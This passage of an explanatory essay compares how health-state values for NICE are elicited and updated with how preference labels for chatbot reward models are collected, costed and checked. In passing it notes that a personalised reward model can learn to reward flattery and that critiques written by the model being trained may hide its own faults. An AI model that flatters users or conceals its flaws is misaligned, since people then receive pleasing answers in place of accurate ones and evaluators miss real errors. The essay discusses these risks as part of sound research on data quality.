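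A small number of repeats is still useful because it shows how much accuracy to expect. Suppose annotators judge 5,000 pairs twice and repeat their choice 70% of the time. If every pair has one response that all annotators favour with the same probability, that probability must be about 82%. A perfect reward model would then match only about 82% of the labels, so a model that matches 75% is about 7 points below the limit. With 5,000 repeats, the margin of error on the 70% is about 1.3 percentage points. If the repeats are split evenly among 20 kinds of prompt, the margin for each is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect whether people are much less consistent on creative writing than on factual questions, for example.

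Small retests in earlier studies of preference data have found agreement close to this, but large public datasets rarely include repeat judgments by the same person. The main practical difficulty is that annotators may remember their first choice, so they should see the pair again days later, mixed in with new pairs and with its order reversed.

Repeating questions does not reveal a mistake that people make every time. To catch one, a developer needs some pairs in which one response is certainly worse. Hernandez Alava and colleagues point out that the English choice questions included no such pairs, so nobody could have noticed if a respondent was unable to choose logically. A developer can easily make these pairs for chatbot responses by copying a good medical answer, changing the dose to a dangerous one and rewriting the copy in a more confident tone. Annotators who prefer the altered copy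 have put tone above accuracy. Crowdsourcing companies have long used questions with known answers to screen workers.

It is less clear how to handle people who fail these tests. In the Chinese study, men were more likely to give severely inconsistent answers, but the researchers argued that dropping respondents who gave such answers would make the sample unrepresentative. They wanted interviewers to give these respondents more attention instead. Asking annotators how hard they found the task can't replace a test. More than half of the English respondents had trouble deciding when two lives were equally good, but those who reported difficulty gave fewer problematic answers, perhaps because they were trying harder.

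### Informed and deliberative valuation

Repairs can also give people more to consider before they answer. Deliberative valuation adds discussion, usually in a group, while informed valuation supplies facts or accounts of other people's experience. In the studies described earlier, most values rose after members of the public heard from patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but a group that discussed its standard gamble answers changed very few of them.

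Accurate information can make an answer more valid if the person lacked it before. The arthritis recordings were mostly optimistic, so a fair test would vary which patients people heard from and check how much the values changed.

Preference data offer a stronger test because some information helps people find errors that others can verify. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reports that annotators found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown criticisms written by a language model. People had planted errors in some summaries, so the researchers could check that the criticisms exposed real faults. Finding more real faults improves validity, even if annotators disagree more afterwards.

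Criticisms can also mislead annotators even when they are accurate. If a model lists five trivial faults in one response and none in the other, annotators may favor the other response. Giving them criticisms of both responses would reduce this risk. The risk would be harder to remove if the model being trained also wrote the criticisms, because they would omit any faults it fails to detect in its own responses.

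Discussion may be more useful for writing rules than for judging single responses, because one set of rules can guide any number of later judgments. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting principles and another on its own. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Participants voted on each other's statements but did not debate them face to face, so this was a limited form of deliberation.

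### A utility function for each person

An ordinary value set describes an average that may fit nobody. The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF), the newer online method mentioned earlier, estimates a complete set of values for each respondent. People say how bad each answer level is within an area of health, divide importance between the areas, and then place the worst state relative to being dead. The utility of any state is

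1 − k × the sum of (importance of each area × severity within it),

where *k* is the distance from full health to the worst state. Take someone who gives pain half of the total importance, puts moderate pain 40% of the way from none to extreme, and values the worst state at −0.2, so that *k* is 1.2. A state with moderate pain and no other problem is worth 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76.

With a function for each person, researchers can see whose values an average combines. The weak point is *k*, which multiplies every loss of health. If the same person later values the worst state at 0.2, *k* falls to 0.8 and the value of moderate pain rises to 0.84. Retest agreement on the value of the worst state was very low, so the method measures the relative importance of pain and mobility more convincingly than the size of a QALY gain. Most of the survey also asks people to assign points without giving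 anything up, whereas NICE wants values based on choices.

Personal reward models have a similar structure. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), assume that people judge responses by the same few qualities but weight them differently:

reward for person *i* = the sum of (person *i*'s weight for each quality × the response's score on it).

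The shared scores come from many people's comparisons, so a new user needs to answer only about ten questions to get personal weights. In a human evaluation, users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time. Blair and colleagues' reward models were also personal, but used a conversation instead of weights.

Personal functions would make a company that wants one model for everyone decide openly how to combine the weights. In the knee example, pooling put the answer with one warning ahead, and the developer would never have seen why. Personal functions would show a 60% group and a 40% group. But they would not make either group's judgments sounder. A personal reward model for someone who enjoys flattery will predict their choices very well by rewarding flattery.

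### Collecting the values again

The values that Britain used until 2026 came from interviews in the early 1990s. The new set gives more weight to anxiety and depression and to problems with usual activities, and less to mobility and self-care. This shift alone doesn't show that attitudes to mental illness have changed, because the questionnaire and the interview changed too, and OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* warns that these changes may explain some of the difference. NICE cites comparisons of old and new value sets in other countries that found substantial changes over time.

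The new values are higher on average and closer together, especially for mild and moderate conditions. Suppose a condition moves from 0.60 to 0.75, and its treated state from 0.80 to 0.87 (all invented figures). The treatment then gains 0.12 QALYs a year where it used to gain 0.20, but an extra year of life with the untreated condition counts for 0.75 where it used to count for 0.60. Researchers recalculated 39 past decisions for NICE and found this pattern:

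| Medicines | Decisions | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| For cancer | 17 | 12% lower |
| For other conditions, and extending life | 11 | 9% lower |
| For other conditions, without extending life | 11 | 59% higher |

A 59% rise would take a migraine treatment from £25,000 per QALY to about £40,000, above NICE's range. NICE cautions that the last group is small and that many of its treatments had tiny QALY gains, so a modest price cut could offset the change. The industry body ABPI found a similar pattern in 71 appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines.

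According to ABPI, NICE made the change official in August 2026 with an interim methods statement that covers medicine appraisals and guidelines. In its April proposal, NICE said it would apply the new values only to evaluations that start after the change, and would not reopen old recommendations solely because of it. Two similar medicines may therefore have faced different standards because NICE assessed them in different years.

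Old patient data remain useful, though, because a patient's questionnaire only describes health and the values are in a separate table. The 1,200 new interviews therefore gave new values to questionnaires that patients had filled in years before, and a conversion formula extends the new values to the older three-level version. Preference data don't separate descriptions from values. A label shows which response an annotator chose, but not what was good or bad about it, so updating the values means judging the pair again. Rubrics are closer to the health system. If a record shows that a response gave the correct diagnosis but sounded cold, a developer can later change the points for each without grading the response again.

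Developers already collect preference data in rounds, but mainly to keep up with changes in the model. To detect changes in people, a developer could keep 2,000 pairs fixed and have new annotators judge them every year. If response A's share of the choices falls from 60% to 50%, the responses cannot be the cause, because they have not changed. Each year's annotators would have to come from the same population and follow the same instructions, or the developer would face the uncertainty that OHE describes. When the instructions have to change, half of the annotators could use the old version for one round so that the developer can measure how much of the difference comes from the wording.

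### What the repairs would cost

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons from 200 annotators, who judge 500 pairs each. If a comparison takes five minutes and costs $4, the whole set takes about 8,300 hours and costs $400,000. These prices are assumptions, and the estimates below leave out software and supervisors' pay.

| Repair | Extra work | Extra cost | What it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
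| 40 practice comparisons per annotator | 8,000 comparisons | $32,000 (8%) | Validity if practice explains the question, only agreement if it teaches the answers |
| Three-minute review after every 20 comparisons, with 3% of choices replaced | 250 hours and 3,000 comparisons | $24,000 (6%) | Validity, if people correct real slips |
| Repeating 5% of comparisons | 5,000 comparisons | $20,000 (5%) | Neither directly, but it measures stability |
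| One minute to read criticisms of both responses | 1,667 hours | $80,000 (20%) | Validity, if the criticisms are accurate |
| Judging 2,000 fixed pairs again each year | 2,000 comparisons a year | $8,000 a year (2%) | Validity over time, if the developer acts on changes |

The cost of practice depends on the number of annotators, and would fall to $8,000 with 50 people judging 2,000 pairs each. The UK study saved effort in a similar way by using fewer interviewers. This didn't make its results less representative, because the values still came from the 1,200 respondents. But annotators supply the preferences themselves, so a developer who uses fewer annotators collects preferences from fewer people.

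Personal interviews are the one repair that cannot cover a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. At ten judgments per interview, as in the UK study, that would take 10,000 interviews. The study paid each participant £50, so participant payments alone would total £500,000. At the study's pace of 1,200 interviews in nine months, the work would take more than six years, and the models that wrote the responses would be out of use by the time it finished.

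A developer could still use interviews to check a sample. One hundred interviews would cover 1,000 pairs, with £5,000 in payments to participants and about as much work as one interviewer did in the UK study. If people choose differently when they have time to explain themselves, the developer learns which kinds of cheap label to distrust. An AI interviewer could talk to all 200 annotators for 15 minutes each, which would cost about $2,400 in annotator pay. But the early EQ-5D-5L studies showed how much an interviewer's habits can affect the answers. With 13 human interviewers, some of those habits cancel out, and a supervisor can see who differs from the rest. A single AI interviewer would bring the same habits to every conversation, and there would be no other interviewers to compare it with.
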